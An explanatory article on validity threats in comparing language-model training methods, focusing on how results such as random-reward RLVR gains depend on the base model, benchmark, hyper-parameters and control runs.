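# Validity threats when comparing training methods for large language models: base models, benchmarks and hyper-parameters

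## What a comparison of two training methods claims, and how it can be wrong

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. Researchers regularly propose new ways of adjusting them. To support a proposal, they usually train one copy of a model with the new method and another with an older method, then compare their scores on the same test. They treat a higher score for the new method as evidence that it is better. This conclusion can be wrong because something other than the method may have caused the difference in scores, the difference may disappear on another model, or the test may measure something other than the ability in question.

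### How developers train and test a model

Training begins with pre-training, in which developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples to give it broad information and a grasp of context (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Llama 3.1 405B Base continued a sentence about the US president in 2006 with the right name, then drifted into executive orders and plant breeders' rights. Post-training covers everything developers do to the weights after pre-training, and most comparisons of methods concern this stage. The Safety Report uses "base model" only for the product of pre-training, but here it means the model from which the training under test starts, even if that model has already gone through some post-training.

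Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers token by token. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers in which a judge preferred one, and makes answers like the preferred one more likely. Some versions first train a separate reward model to predict the judge's preferences, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on the pairs. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program instead of a judge. The model attempts problems whose answers the program can check, such as mathematics or code, and training makes successful attempts more likely.

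Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common algorithm for RLVR. For each problem the model writes a group of G answers, and each answer i receives a reward rᵢ, usually 1 if correct and 0 if not. GRPO then scores each answer against its own group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, no answer differs from the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. GRPO's potential gains therefore depend on what the base model can already do some of the time.

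Any of these methods can update all the weights or only a few. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that add a correction to them. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, LoRA at rank 16 trains two matrices with about 131,000 numbers in total, instead of 16.8 million. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. It is a hyper-parameter, a setting that the experimenter chooses before training.

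A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule. Since a model can give different answers to the same problem, researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem on one attempt in ten, its pass@1 on that problem is 10% and its pass@10 is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

### What "method M improves reasoning" leaves out

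A typical claim, such as "method M improves reasoning", doesn't specify a model, but the evidence often comes from a narrow range of them. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists nine sets of publicly available RL-trained models as baselines. Eight start from Qwen, Alibaba's model family, or from a model distilled into Qwen, and the ninth starts from Mistral 7B. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) studies two tasks, mainly with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and warns that its conclusions may not carry over to other tasks, model families or scales. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) calls the base model "part of the experimental design", because a model that is too weak fails for lack of basic skill and one that is too strong leaves nothing to improve.

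Even when researchers test several models, saying that a method "improves" performance can leave out the cases where it made performance worse. *SPHINX* (2025) applied RLVR to four vision-language models, which take images as well as text, and tested each on eight outside benchmarks. The average score rose for all four models. Of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, 26 improved, 4 declined and 2 did not change. "RLVR improves visual reasoning" is a fair summary of that result, but anyone who needed one of the four declining combinations would have got worse results by acting on it.

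The claim also doesn't specify the settings used. Lambert recounts that DPO, published in May 2023, produced no clearly influential models until that autumn, and that the breakthroughs all depended on finding a lower learning rate. An experimenter who tried DPO that summer at the usual rate might well have concluded that the method did not work. The reverse mistake, tuning the new method and leaving the baseline at its defaults, can make the new method look better when it is not.

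The choice of metric can also reverse a comparison, so two papers that each report a different metric could reach opposite verdicts. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a hybrid of Qwen3-4B-Base and its RL-trained counterpart. The hybrid generates text with the untrained model but uses the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differ, which happens at about 4% of positions. On 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the hybrid recovered 90.5% of the trained model's gain at pass@1, leaving the trained model slightly ahead. At pass@256, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model.

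A fully specified claim is much weaker than one that leaves out the conditions: when training starts from base model X with hyper-parameters H, method M raises pass@1 on benchmark T by N points over baseline B.

### The quantity a comparison estimates

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, give this fuller claim a mathematical form, which they call the recipe-specific treatment effect:

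τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

- ψ (psi) is the training recipe, meaning everything about training that the experimenter can control: architecture, data, optimiser, hyper-parameters and random seeds.
- a is the treatment, a change to that recipe, such as a new training method. The empty-set sign ∅ stands for no change.
- y is the outcome, for example a benchmark score. y(a) is the score with the change and y(∅) the score without it.
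- E[… | ψ] is the expected value given the recipe, that is, the average over the variation that remains from run to run.
- τ (tau) is the treatment effect, the first average minus the second.

König and colleagues count the seeds as part of ψ because the recipe has to contain whatever is necessary to repeat an individual run. But the claim that M beats B is about their average results over seeds, and running each method once samples only one result from each method's distribution.

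The choice of "no change" also matters. Suppose a base model scores 30%, training it with GRPO raises the score to 40%, and training it with M instead raises it to 44%. If ψ stops at the base model, the effect of M is 14 points. If ψ includes training with GRPO and the treatment replaces GRPO with M, the effect is 4 points. Both figures are correct, but only the second measures M's advantage over GRPO, because the first includes the gain that any reasonable training would have brought.

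The notation comes from the statistician Donald Rubin, but the idea behind it is older. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, a textbook for social scientists, define an effect as the difference between what happened to people who received a treatment and what would have happened to the same people without it. Nobody can observe the second part. Their example is phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that causes brain damage unless the infant follows a special diet. An infant cannot both follow the diet and not follow it, so researchers have to compare different infants, or the same infants at different ages. People who train models can instead start from identical copies of the base model and train each one differently. Any difference other than the method then has to enter after the copies are made, through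 the data, the code, the settings or chance.

### Four types of validity

The psychologist Campbell began sorting the ways an experiment can mislead in 1957. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) trace the history in *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, a chapter of the same textbook. Campbell first separated internal validity (whether the treatment made a difference in this instance) from external validity (which populations and settings the effect extends to). He later explained that he had partly wanted to correct students who believed that random assignment took care of every problem. Cook and Campbell expanded the two types to four in 1979, and the 2002 textbook widened the last two to cover every element of a study. The number of listed threats grew from 12 in 1957 to 33 in 1979 and 37 in 2002, by the count in The Incidental Economist's *Methods*. Other fields also use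 the scheme. *Standards of Evidence for Efficacy, Effectiveness, and Scale-up Research in Prevention Science* follows it, and in software engineering, *Game-based Sprint retrospectives* adapts it to studies of working teams.

König and colleagues carry the four types over to model training and write each as a condition that has to hold.

| Type | Question about the comparison | Condition |
|---|---|---|
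| Statistical | Is the measured difference reliable, given limited runs and test items? | β̂ ≈ β |
| Internal | Did the method cause the difference, and not something else that differed? | β = τ |
| External | Does the effect also hold for the other models, tasks and scales that the claim covers? | τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a, y; ψ′) |
| Construct | Does the score measure the ability, and does the experiment apply the method, that the claim names? | τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a′, y; ψ) and τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a, y′; ψ) |

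The measured difference is β̂, and β is the difference that unlimited runs and test items would give. A prime marks a substitute, so ψ′ is another recipe, a′ another treatment and y′ another outcome.

The construct condition takes the original outcome y for granted. König and colleagues set aside whether a benchmark score measures general reasoning, since that doubt would remain even after a perfect experiment. A reader judging the claim "M improves reasoning" has to consider that question, because the claim is about an ability and the experiment produces only a score. The textbook's illustration is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. The taps were correct, but the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was reacting to unintended cues from the people watching, so the taps did not measure arithmetic. Campbell's remedy was to measure the same thing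 in different ways. In an unsent letter quoted in *William Wimsatt, Donald Campbell, and the Idea of Robustness*, he wrote that "something knowable in only one manner has untestable validity", which applies to a reasoning gain that appears on only one benchmark, under one scoring program.

External and construct validity can be hard to tell apart. Suppose M improves scores on one mathematics benchmark but not on a second. If the claim is about mathematics, the second result casts doubt on whether the first benchmark measured mathematical ability, which is a construct validity problem. If M improves scores on both but not on programming tasks, and the claim is about general reasoning, the effect is real but narrower than claimed, which is an external validity problem.

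Researchers also disagree about which type of validity should come first. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recounts Campbell's view that a study should be judged mainly by its internal validity, in a discussion critical of estimates with no bearing on decisions. The argument for Campbell's order is that an effect has to exist before anyone can ask how far it extends. However, a developer choosing a method for a new model learns little from a flawless experiment on an old one. A paper that claims a general improvement needs both types of validity.

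### Designs that replace the ideal experiment

The ideal experiment trains many models with the treatment and many without it, at the scale of interest. Nobody can afford this for the largest models, and König and colleagues argue that every cheaper design relies on an assumption that may be false. They describe three such designs.

In a proxy design, researchers run a controlled experiment but replace part of it with something cheaper. For example, a model of 1 billion parameters (weights) may replace one of 90 billion. This sometimes works very well. The developers of the DeepSeek LLM accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. Other such predictions failed when the mix of pre-training data changed. Using a smaller model threatens external validity, and adding more small models does not remove the threat, because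 only a larger run can show whether the result holds at scale. Replacing the treatment or the outcome threatens construct validity instead. For example, privacy researchers often fine-tune a model on the same data several times to estimate how much of its training data a model would leak after a single pass of pre-training. Repetition makes a model memorise more, so these experiments tend to overestimate the leak.

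In an observational design, researchers look for patterns in the training recipes and scores of existing models instead of training new ones. The main threat to internal validity is confounders, variables that influence both the treatment and the outcome. For example, newer models have newer architectures and need less compute for a given score, but their training data has also come to resemble the benchmarks more closely, so researchers may credit the architecture for gains that came from the data. Selective publication also adds bias when a laboratory privately tests many variants and releases the best. Papers on training methods use this design more often than researchers may notice. When researchers compare their own model with the published score of someone else's, the two may differ in base model, data and compute as well as in method.

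Single-run designs treat one training run as many small experiments. To measure memorisation, for example, researchers can treat each document as a unit and compare documents that were in the training data with documents that were not. The weakness of this design is interference, which means that training on one document can change what the model does with another, because all documents affect the same weights. The design suits questions about individual pieces of data but rarely suits a comparison of training methods, since a method affects the whole run at once.

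### One gain, four explanations

In an invented example, researchers train two copies of one base model, one with GRPO and the other with a second method, M, running each method once. They test both copies on 200 mathematics problems, and each copy answers each problem once. The GRPO copy solves 100 problems (50%) and the M copy solves 108 (54%). The researchers conclude that M improves mathematical reasoning.

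Chance could account for the whole 4-point gain. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference is √(0.50 × 0.50/200 + 0.54 × 0.46/200), or about 5 points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly −6 to +14 points. Comparing the models problem by problem might narrow the interval. Including variation between training seeds would widen it, but one run per method isn't enough to measure that variation. If further runs brought the average gain to zero, the original comparison would have failed on statistical validity.

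Suppose instead that the 4-point difference holds up over many seeds and many more test problems. However, the M copy was trained on 20,000 problems and the GRPO copy on 10,000, because the code for M came with a larger dataset. When GRPO is trained on the same 20,000 problems, it also reaches 54%. The difference was reliable, but the extra training data caused it, so the comparison lacked internal validity.

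It could also be that the data matched and M did cause the gain, but M and GRPO tie on base models from two other developers. The researchers would then have found something true of one model and claimed it for models in general, which is a failure of external validity. Base models can differ this much. Even random rewards have raised the scores of some Qwen models while doing little for other model families.

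A construct failure can come from how the answers are scored. The answer extractor, the program that finds the final answer in a model's text, accepts only answers inside a box. In 8 of its 100 failures, the GRPO copy had the right answer but wrote it in an ordinary sentence, while the M copy always used the box. With an extractor that accepts both forms, each model scores 108, so the 4-point difference came only from where the models wrote their answers.

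Being possible doesn't make any of these explanations right. Shadish and colleagues suggest asking three questions about each threat: how it would operate in this case, whether there is evidence that it is plausible, and whether it pushes in the same direction as the observed effect. The third question is easy to forget. If the extractor had rejected more correct answers from the M copy than from the GRPO copy, the flaw would have hidden part of M's advantage.

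A single flaw can also undermine several kinds of validity. One example is contamination, the presence of test problems or near copies of them in a model's earlier training data. If the base model has seen the 200 problems, a higher score may reflect better recall, which undermines construct validity. The gain may then not appear on a base model that never saw them, which undermines external validity. If only the dataset for M contained copies of the test problems, the comparison loses internal validity too.

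Fixing one threat to validity can make another worse. Suppose a laboratory has enough compute for 12 training runs, and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points. If it uses one base model and runs each method six times, the difference between the methods has a standard error of 2 × √(2/6), or about 1.2 points. If it uses three base models, it can run each method only twice per model, and the standard error for each model rises to 2 points. Averaging the differences across the three models brings the standard error from seed variation back down to 1.2 points, but that average describes each model only if the difference between the methods is the same on all three.

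## Choosing the base models

Experiments on a single base model can measure a method's effect on that model precisely, but they don't show its effect on others. This is a serious limitation in RLVR, where the effect varies greatly between models. Identical training has raised one model's mathematics score by more than 15 points and lowered another's by more than 5. Post-training acts on the behaviours and knowledge a model acquired in pre-training, so a method can succeed by strengthening a behaviour that one model has and another lacks.

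Much of the open research on RLVR starts from Qwen models. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) calls Qwen the "de facto choice" and cites ten papers whose conclusions rest mainly on Qwen2.5 experiments. Ten examples show that the practice is common, but not what share of papers follow it. Eight of the nine sets of baselines mentioned earlier are also built on Qwen, though this sample is small.

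### Random rewards on Qwen and on other models

Shao and colleagues replaced the usual RLVR reward for correct answers with progressively weaker ones to see how little information the training needed. Their main base model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba had trained further on mathematics. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps, sampled 16 answers to each problem, and changed only the reward from run to run. They measured pass@1 on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. The model scored 49.4% before the GRPO training.

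| Reward | What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | The answer matched the answer key | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | The answer matched the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | +27.1 |
| Wrong label | The answer matched a majority answer known to be wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | +21.4 |
| Format only | The answer contained a non-empty box | +13.8 |

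The coin-flip rewards carried no information about mathematics, yet training on them produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct answers. On the 2024 AIME competition, coin-flip and wrong-label rewards each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct answers. Correct answers had a larger advantage on the 2025 competition, whose problems are newer than the model's training data. The other rewards changed the score there by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

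The exact figures are less stable than the overall finding. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, published before the paper, reported gains of 15.8 points for random rewards, 19.8 for format rewards and 24.6 for rewarding correct answers. Format rewards produced larger gains than random ones there but smaller gains in the paper's figures, so the order of the two is weak evidence about which works better. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also question the paper's starting scores.

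Shao and colleagues then repeated the training on eight more base models. On the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, every reward except the random one clearly improved scores. On Meta's Llama models and on OLMo, the Allen Institute for AI's family with openly published training data, the spurious rewards had little effect or lowered scores. On the two OLMo models, only correct answers gave a substantial gain. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison using DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 6.1 points on MATH-500 with correct labels, but lost 5.7 with random rewards and 6.1 with wrong labels.

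Published methods showed the same dependence on the base model. Shao and colleagues retested test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which rewards agreement with the model's own majority answer on the test questions, and one-shot RL, which trains on a single problem. Both improved Qwen models but often failed to improve others. But the researchers did not tune the hyper-parameters for each new model, and they left out one term of the original one-shot method. Their one-shot run on Qwen2.5-7B reached 54.8%, while the checkpoint released by the method's developers scored 71.2%. Some of the failures on Llama and OLMo may also have come from the settings.

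### The proposed mechanism: clipping and code

Random rewards should have no average effect. GRPO scores each answer against the others in its group, so if a coin flip decides the reward, a good answer gets a positive score as often as a negative one. Over many answers, the increases and decreases in any token's probability should cancel.

Shao and colleagues propose that clipping, a safeguard in GRPO, upsets this balance. In their set-up GRPO makes eight updates from each batch of answers, and after the first update the model's weights are no longer those that produced the answers. Clipping limits how far the weights can move before the next batch. For each token, GRPO maximises

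min(R · A, clip(R, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

- R is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer.
- A is the answer's score relative to its group.
- ε is the clipping limit, here 0.2, and "clip" replaces any R outside the range 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearest end of the range.

When R is above 1.2, GRPO discards updates that would raise the token's probability further but still applies those that would lower it, and when R is below 0.8, it discards updates that would lower the probability further but still applies those that would raise it. Random updates therefore no longer cancel out when R is outside this range, and their net effect is to move the token's probability back towards its old value.

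This correction affects rare tokens more than common ones. A token with a probability of 2% is corrected downward once it reaches 2.4%. A token with a probability of 85% would have to reach 102% to cross the upper limit, which is impossible, so its probability can keep growing. Over hundreds of steps, this should concentrate the model on what it already tended to do. In the experiments, the average probability of the model's chosen tokens rose with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it.

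Strengthening a model's habit through training helps only if the habit is a good one. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers and had to predict the output itself, since nothing executed the code. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. If the additional code answers were also correct 60.9% of the time, this shift alone would raise the total score from 49.4% to about 59.5%, accounting for roughly half of the 21.4-point gain. Shao and colleagues present code as a case study and mention less repetitive text as another habit that training can easily strengthen.

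They also changed the habit directly by forcing every answer to begin with a sentence announcing a solution in Python. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15.0 points without any training, but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 19.4 points and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's by 21.6. A format reward that excluded answers with Python no longer improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which fits the explanation. However, a wrong-label reward with the same exclusion still raised scores on MATH-500, so code cannot be the whole explanation.

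The evidence for clipping is weaker than the evidence for code. Without clipping, random rewards gave no robust improvement in runs of up to 650 steps. But two of the three ways of avoiding clipping also cut the number of updates to one eighth, which alone could have removed the gain. The third, deleting clipping from the program, kept the number of updates but made the results erratic, and some of those runs reached high scores.

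### Objections to the clipping account

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the clipping account with the same model, data and main settings. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They calculated that the ordinary part of the update signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. In repeated runs, scores often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They conclude that clipping makes the model's output less varied but does not teach it anything useful.

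The factor of 17 is not conclusive, because the ordinary signal is random and tends to cancel. Its total grows with the square root of the number of updates, while the total of a correction that always had the same direction would grow in proportion to the number of updates. At a ratio of exactly 17, the two totals would be equal after 17², or about 290, updates. Shao and colleagues made 2,400 updates, eight in each of 300 steps. The runs that improved without clipping are better evidence, because they show that a gain does not require clipping.

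Chen and colleagues also report gains outside the Qwen-Math models. One example is R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on answers from its larger R1 model. With random rewards and no clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable and the score collapsed. The model also improved with clipping. Their other example, QwQ-32B, comes from Alibaba's Qwen team, so the distilled Llama is their only evidence from a separate family. Ordinary Llama models had got worse under random rewards, which suggests that a model's earlier training can matter more than its family.

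Chen and colleagues base their explanation on the number of correct answers in a group. If n of G answers are correct, accurate rewards give the correct answers a combined advantage of n(G − n)/G over the group average. Coin-flip rewards give them an expected combined advantage of zero, so the expected loss of advantage is also n(G − n)/G. In a group of 16, the loss is 4 when 8 answers are correct and 1.75 when either 14 or 2 are. The formula alone therefore does not favour strong models, because the loss is smaller both for models that usually succeed and for models that usually fail. Chen and colleagues add that when most answers are correct, more of the loss comes from correct answers that miss a reward than from wrong answers that get one. This helps to explain why strong models suffer less damage, but not why their scores rise, since correct answers still gain no advantage on average.

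Oertell, Zhan and colleagues first tested GRPO without a language model, on a two-armed bandit, which is a repeated choice between two options. Both options had the same average payoff, so a good algorithm should not learn to prefer either. REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm without clipping, developed no preference, while GRPO drifted towards whichever option it was more likely to choose at the start. This supports the idea that GRPO strengthens existing tendencies. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, however, GRPO raised the score with one training seed and lowered it with another. RLOO and REBEL, two algorithms that follow the true average reward more closely, left the score flat. The gain from random rewards is therefore not a fixed property of the model, since it also depends on the algorithm and the seed.

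Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the effect of the model being trained from the effect of the answers it is trained on. They used two checkpoints (saved versions) of OLMo-2-7B. One came from the end of pre-training, and the other had gone through another 5 billion tokens of mid-training, a stage in which developers continue pre-training on a smaller, better and more task-focused set of data. Each checkpoint wrote answers to synthetic arithmetic problems. The researchers then trained both checkpoints on each set of answers, using the same answers and the same random rewards for both. They did 16 runs for each of the four combinations of checkpoint and answer set.

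When both checkpoints were trained on answers from the earlier one, the earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. When both were trained on answers from the later one, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points. The quality of the answers cannot explain these differences, because both checkpoints were trained on the same ones. The first comparison is fragile, however, because the later checkpoint's best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0% and accounted for 66.5 of the 72 points that its 16 runs gained in total. The second comparison is stronger because it rests on more than one run.

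Mao and colleagues also trained checkpoints from throughout OLMo-2's development. Very early in pre-training, neither correct nor random rewards helped. At the end of pre-training, correct rewards added 79.5 points on average and random ones only 4.3. After the first 5 billion tokens of mid-training, random rewards added 26.8 points on average, because four of the eight runs reached between 59.0% and 77.5%. The effect was intermittent after that. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average change from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three.

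These experiments don't settle what causes the random-reward gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes another possible cause, that training makes Qwen2.5 retrieve memorised answers, though this could not explain all the gains on newly generated arithmetic. Whatever the cause, a gain on one base model can come from a habit or a stage of development that another base model doesn't share.

### Measuring prior ability with pass@k

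"Works on Qwen" describes a pattern without explaining it. Wu and colleagues propose that the deciding factor is how well the base model can already do the task, which they call model-task alignment and measure with pass@k. For each problem they sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that a random choice of k answers includes at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

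C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 correct answers out of 16, pass@1 is 12.5% and pass@8 is 1 − 3,003/12,870, or about 77%. The benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

Pass@k can distinguish models that have the same pass@1. In a hypothetical example, model A has a one-in-eight chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while model B always solves an eighth of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 12.5%, but at pass@8, A scores about 66% and B still scores 12.5%. This matters for GRPO because it learns only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers. With groups of eight, about 66% of A's groups are mixed and none of B's are. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, make the general point that RL succeeds only if the base model is already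 likely enough to produce the desired behaviour.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and on logic puzzles. In mathematics, they classed prior ability as high for Qwen and low for Llama. For both models, they classed it as high on two parts of the puzzle benchmark KOR-Bench, one of which tests newly defined operations, and low on SynLogic, a set of synthetic puzzles. The table gives the score before training and the change in points under each reward.

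| Base model and task | Prior ability | Untrained score (%) | Correct | Random | Wrong label | Format only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | High | 40.8 | +30.2 | +16.7 | +16.2 | +14.5 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | Low | 32.5 | +6.1 | −5.7 | −6.1 | −1.0 |
| Qwen, operations | High | 27.2 | +55.2 | +26.4 | +33.6 | +10.0 |
| Llama, operations | High | 60.4 | +15.6 | +8.8 | +9.6 | +8.4 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | Low | 1.5 | +41.1 | +8.7 | −1.5 | 0.0 |
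| Llama, SynLogic | Low | 0.8 | +20.2 | −0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Llama gained from spurious rewards on the operations task, while Qwen mostly did not gain from them on SynLogic, so a model's family is a poor predictor of whether spurious rewards will help it. Correct rewards helped in all six rows. Neither model could reconstruct the operations problems from partial text, which is evidence against memorisation as the cause of the gains on that task.

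Three other surprising findings followed a similar pattern. Training Qwen on one selected problem brought its MATH-500 score to 65.2%, close to the 71.0% from the full dataset, but its SynLogic score was only 0.8%, compared with 42.6% from the full dataset. Training only to make wrong answers less likely brought its MATH-500 score to 68.7% and left its SynLogic score unchanged at 1.5%. TTRL raised Qwen's score on the operations task from 27.2% to 55.6%, but its SynLogic score only from 1.5% to 1.8%. Anyone who tested any of these methods only on Qwen and mathematics would have concluded that RL needs hardly any data or hardly any accurate feedback.

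Prior ability is a useful but imprecise guide to whether wrong-label or random rewards will raise scores. Wu and colleagues class settings as high or low in prior ability without stating a cut-off. On the other part of KOR-Bench that they class as high, which tests reasoning from counterfactual premises, wrong-label rewards lowered both models' scores. By contrast, random rewards raised Qwen's SynLogic score by 8.7 points despite low prior ability. The two base models differ in training stage as well as family, since the Qwen model was only pre-trained and the Llama model was instruction-tuned.

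Base models with the same starting score can also improve by different amounts under the same training. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo checkpoints that both scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%.

Models also differ in how well they tolerate faulty rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in reward programs, describes an experiment that reversed the rewards on a fixed share of the training problems. With 40% reversed, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although the theory of random errors predicts only slower learning at that rate. A method that produces noisy rewards could therefore look harmless on Qwen but fail on Llama.

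### Which base models to include

Researchers often test a method on three sizes of Qwen and count the results as three separate confirmations. But the three models share most of their pre-training data and much of their pre-training procedure, so they are likely to share the behaviors that the method strengthens. Shao and colleagues found that models in the same family responded in broadly similar ways, and suggested shared pre-training data as the reason.

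Testing more sizes from one family adds little to an estimate of a method's average effect, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the true effect varies between families with a standard deviation of 6 points, and between sizes within a family with a standard deviation of 2. An estimate from a single model then has a typical error of √(6² + 2²), or 6.3 points. Averaging three sizes from one family reduces the error only to √(6² + 2²/3), or 6.1 points, while averaging one model from each of three families reduces it to √((6² + 2²)/3), or 3.7. In this example, the two additional Qwen sizes remove almost none of the uncertainty. They do help show whether the effect changes with size. In *DataFlex-RL* (2026), a comparison of ways to choose training data, one selection method changed the average score by −0.8 points on a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters and by +1.2 on one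 with 14 billion, with three seeds each.

Models with different names can belong to the same family. QwQ-32B and the DeepSeek models distilled into Qwen were all trained from Qwen weights, so including them in a set of Qwen models adds less variety than their names suggest. Models from different developers may also have been trained on the same larger model's answers, which would make them more alike than their separate pre-training implies. Within one family, extra training can change whether a habit helps or hurts, as it did with the use of code in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

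A model's training stage deserves as much attention as its family. A model that has only been pre-trained often has the most to gain, partly because it has not yet learned to answer in the expected form. Mid-training can change a model's response to RL within a few billion tokens, as it did for OLMo-2. Instruction tuning can introduce unhelpful behaviours as well as useful ones. OLMo-2-7B wrote no code on MATH-500, while its instruction-tuned version wrote code in 98% of its answers. Only 21% of those answers were correct, compared with 40% of its answers without code. After distillation, a model that random rewards previously harmed can benefit from them. Models already trained with RL may have little left to gain, and Shao and colleagues found that nearly every reward improved such models only minimally.

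To learn which of these properties matters, researchers need base models that differ in one property at a time. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct differ in family, training stage and prior ability in mathematics, so if a method works on only one of them, any of these three differences could be the reason. With enough compute for three base models, researchers could reasonably choose a Qwen model, for comparison with earlier papers; a model from another family at the same training stage with a similar pass@k; and a model with a clearly lower pass@k. If the method works on the two similar models but fails on the weak one, prior ability is the likely reason. If the two similar models give different results, that suggests the cause is specific to a family.

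Researchers should choose the models before they see the method's results. Otherwise they may drop every model on which it fails and report a general success. Excluding a model can still be justified if the paper explains why. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* leaves out Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct because it reached only 27.1% on the training task even after RL. The study tested whether a model that had learned one kind of problem would apply the right strategy to another, which cannot be tested on a model that has not learned the first kind. The same exclusion would be misleading in a paper that claimed its method works on most models.

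### Random rewards as a control

A random-reward run can show how much of a gain depends on the content of the reward. The experimenter trains the same base model with the same data, code and settings, but replaces each reward with a coin flip. If the score rises as much as it did with the reward being tested, the gain did not depend on that reward's content. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such runs as diagnostic controls, alongside tests on several model families.

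On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rewarding correct answers added 29.1 points over the untrained model but only 7.7 over training with random rewards. Results from Wu and colleagues show that this control can also change a comparison between models. Rewarding correct answers raised Qwen's MATH-500 score by 30.2 points and Llama's by 6.1 over the untrained models, but the gains over random-reward training were 13.5 and 11.8 points. Most of the apparent difference between the two models came from how they responded to random rewards.

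One control run is not enough, because the results of random-reward training can vary widely between runs. If scores rise sharply in half of all runs and stay flat in the other half, a single control has a 50% chance of missing the rise, and three controls have a one in eight chance of all missing it. Each control takes about as much compute as a run of the method itself, so a laboratory may have to choose between another control and another base model. Leaving out the control is hard to justify for a Qwen model in mathematics, where random rewards have produced large gains.

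Other controls are narrower. A format-only reward measures how much of the gain comes from learning to put answers in a box. When the new method is an algorithm instead of a reward, researchers can test it with random rewards, as Oertell and colleagues did. If the score, averaged over many seeds, keeps rising or falling during training, the algorithm has a bias of its own.

### When one base model is enough

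Testing on one base model is enough when the claim is only about that model. For example, a developer improving a particular product needs to know what works for that product, so testing on other models would be a poor use of compute.

One model can also disprove a general claim. Qwen2.5-Math-7B made large gains in RLVR with random rewards, so a large gain does not show that the reward was informative. The tests on Llama and OLMo were needed to show that the effect depends on the model. Similarly, one failure on a model chosen to favour a method disproves the claim that the method always works.

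Studies of how a method works can also justify using a single model, because fixing the model makes it easier to isolate one part of the process. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* gives this reason for using a single base model. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) relies mainly on two Qwen2.5 models, adds a check on Llama-3-8B and another RL algorithm, and states that it has not tested a broader range. Testing one additional family can catch an effect that exists only in Qwen, but it cannot establish how common an effect is across other families.

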